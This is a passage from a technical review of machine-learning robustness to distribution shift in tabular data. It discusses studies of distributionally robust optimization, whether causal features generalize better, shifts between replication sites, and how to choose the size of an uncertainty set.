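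This comparison doesn't separate the effect of DRO from that of model class, because the DRO methods trained neural networks and most of the others trained trees. Namkoong's 2024 slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, report an attempt to separate the two using 10,000 DRO models that differ in model class, distance, radius and validation method. Model class had the largest effect on accuracy in the target state. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent across prediction tasks, and DRO was unreliable even when judged by performance in the worst state.

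Namkoong attributes this to worst-case distributions that did not resemble any real target. To test the explanation, the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball. On the public insurance task, accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but fell a lot across the states. Someone who cares only about the worst state might accept that loss.

Restricting the shift to chosen variables, as marginal DRO does, did not solve the problem either. Namkoong selected the variables that differed most between groups, and the results varied a lot with how many and which ones the set included. This supports Singh and colleagues' view that Z should be chosen carefully. These experiments did not use a causal graph, so they provide no evidence that using one leads to a good choice.

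An August 2025 revision of the WhyShift paper extends the comparison to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Liu and colleagues again found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model class and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

Switching between standard models, though, is not a reliable substitute for a well-chosen set, because it leaves most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in place. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that, across five tabular benchmarks, XGBoost averaged 72.9% accuracy overall but only 46.0% on the worst group. TabICL, a model pretrained on many tables, reached 73.6% and 47.5%. XGBoost had higher worst-group accuracy than a plain neural network on census data (52.6% against 45.3%)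 but lower on bank data (33.9% against 42.0%).

### Do causal features transfer better?

Predicting an outcome from its causes is meant for large shifts in everything except the mechanism that produces the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this approach on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They used published research to sort each task's features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be its effects. A wider "arguably causal" group adds features that plausibly influence the outcome. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal, but obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

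Models using all features had the highest accuracy on all 16 tasks, within error bars, in both the training domain and the new one. Models using only the arguably causal features came next. On seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

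That exception points to a weakness of the test. The strict selection kept 5 of 7,491 features for hospital mortality, and on 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. A real set of direct causes would presumably contain more information. But the wider selection kept 1,445 features for the same task, and it never beat the full set either. Adding features that are effects of the outcome improved accuracy in the new domain on all five tasks that had such features.

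Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that search for invariance. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, none improved on a standard model that used the arguably causal features. The invariant prediction procedure of Peters and colleagues returned any causes on only one of six tasks. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features per task. A few beat the full set, all on the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Every one of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is about as clear a cause as any in the study.

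Nastl and Hardt doubt that the theory's assumptions hold in such data, though they do not dispute the theory itself. Their simulations confirm that causal features perform better only under strong shifts. To explain their results, they argue that if the domains are reweightings of one another, the same classifier is best for all of them, so the learner should approximate it with every available feature. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, for the same reason that made ordinary training optimal in a correctly specified class. But it cannot be the whole explanation if conditional shifts are as common as WhyShift suggests.

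Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Place of birth and race, both labelled causal for income, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many features labelled non-causal had hardly any. Machlanski and colleagues concluded that either the labels are wrong or hidden confounders are present.

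These changes may have another explanation if each is in the outcome's relation to a single feature. The relation between an outcome and one of its causes can change because another cause has shifted, as P(Y | T) does when the age mix changes. An unstable relation to a single feature is therefore weak evidence against labeling that feature a cause.

Their simulation shows what a causal predictor needs in order to win. In a version with one feature of each kind,

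y = x + s·r + noise,

where x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1, and s = 1 in training. The model with both features has an error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the model with x alone has 1 + s². At s = 1 the errors are 1 and 2, and at s = −1 they are 5 and 2. Dropping r pays off once s falls below one half. Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but the equation reads as if r were a direct cause whose effect changes sign. The example is really an argument for dropping unstable features, and causal knowledge helps only as far as it identifies them.

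Both sides of the dispute accept that a person who picks causes by hand from the recorded features may miss some, and that the distribution of the outcome given the chosen causes can then shift. This matters more for the uncertainty set than the dispute itself. The set's unbounded interventions would protect against changes in the other features, which were often small in these data, but the set would not include the shift that did occur.

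### Shifts between replication sites

When researchers repeat an experiment elsewhere, they often find a different effect, possibly because the participants differ. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) split the discrepancy for several behavioural experiments into sampling variability, shifts in participants' recorded characteristics and a remainder. They found little evidence that recorded characteristics contributed much. In some cases the data were too noisy to tell, and in others they strongly suggested that unrecorded characteristics mattered.

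*Beyond Reweighting* (2024), by Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, tests whether covariate shift can predict the size of conditional shift, the change in the distribution of outcomes given the covariates. In 680 studies across 65 sites, conditional shift was too large to ignore but usually no stronger than covariate shift once both were standardised. An evaluator could therefore use the covariate shift at a new site to bound the conditional shift there, without measuring any outcomes at that site. Intervals calibrated this way were much narrower than worst-case intervals from a KL ball.

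This could work under a model of random shifts, in which many small, unrelated influences make some kinds of people slightly more common at a site and others slightly less common. The mean of any variable then moves by a random amount, with a standard deviation of about δ times the variable's own. Because δ is the same for recorded and unrecorded variables, it can be estimated from the recorded ones.

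Schölkopf and colleagues hypothesize nearly the opposite, that a shift usually alters only a few mechanisms. If a new strain of a disease changes only how patients respond, that change can't be detected from their ages. The bound is therefore more believable for ordinary differences between survey sites than for a population that differs in one large, specific way, as Puerto Rico does in language.

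### How large the set should be

In much of the theory, the radius depends only on sampling error. Suppose 20% of a sample of 1,000 patients from a training hospital are old. A χ² ball over age needs a radius of about 0.0038 to contain the hospital's true age mix with 95% confidence, and it allows between 17.5% and 22.5% old patients. With 100,000 records, the range shrinks to between 19.8% and 20.2%. Another hospital with 40% old patients is at a divergence of 0.25, far outside both balls, and more data from the training hospital would shrink the ball further.

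The radius in this calculation depends only on the number of records and the desired confidence, not on where the model will be used next. In the random shift model, if a variable has variance 1, the error in predicting its mean at a new site from n records has a variance of about 1/n + δ², where 1/n comes from sampling and δ² from the shift. With δ = 0.1, this is 0.02 for 100 records and 0.0101 for 10,000, and it stays above 0.01 however many records are added.

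Past environments carry information about δ, or any other measure of distance. Suppose a learner has records from m other hospitals and sets the radius to the largest distance between any of them and the training hospital. If the next hospital is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance that it lies farther away is at most 1/(m + 1). The bound is 20% with four other hospitals and 5% with nineteen. Choosing γ in anchor regression by holding out whole environments relies on a similar assumption. WhyShift shows how this assumption can fail. In the New York insurance data, the change between 2010 and 2017 was mostly in the features, while the difference between Nebraska and Louisiana was mostly conditional. A radius learned from past years would be a poor guide to a move between states.

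When there are few past environments, an expert can limit a quantity that has a meaning outside the model, such as the share of patients who get a lab test. In the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the second hospital's testing rate was enough to set α to 0.39. But such a limit applies only to mechanisms the expert thought of, so careful limits on age and occupation in the income data would still have missed language.

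An evaluator can also report the robust risk at every size instead of choosing one. For the original classifier under age shifts, the curve is 0.1 + 0.08/α down to α = 0.2, where it levels off. In Namkoong's example, a study of whether Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, increases visits to the doctor, the finding failed to hold even for some subpopulations that made up 80% of the participants. A reader can see from this that the result is fragile without first agreeing on a radius. Training still requires choosing a size, because the learner has to deliver one model and the curves of two models may cross, as those of the original classifier and its rival do at α = 0.4. A curve for age shifts also does not cover conditional shifts, which need their own curve.

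A small labelled sample from the target can replace some of this judgement. When Liu and colleagues used Puerto Rican data to choose configurations, both DRO and tree ensembles became substantially more accurate. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from the occupations with the largest conditional shift also helped more than adding 250 at random, although finding those occupations had already required outcomes from Puerto Rico. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts in census data, explains that such samples are valuable because the training data may contain little information about how the outcome depends on the features in the target.

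Such a sample often does not exist before deployment. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a model that predicted which customers an online retailer would lose. Its accuracy fell substantially when the customers and their behaviour both changed. The researchers could keep updating the model because they continued to receive data after deployment, but companies often cannot offer continued access to their data.
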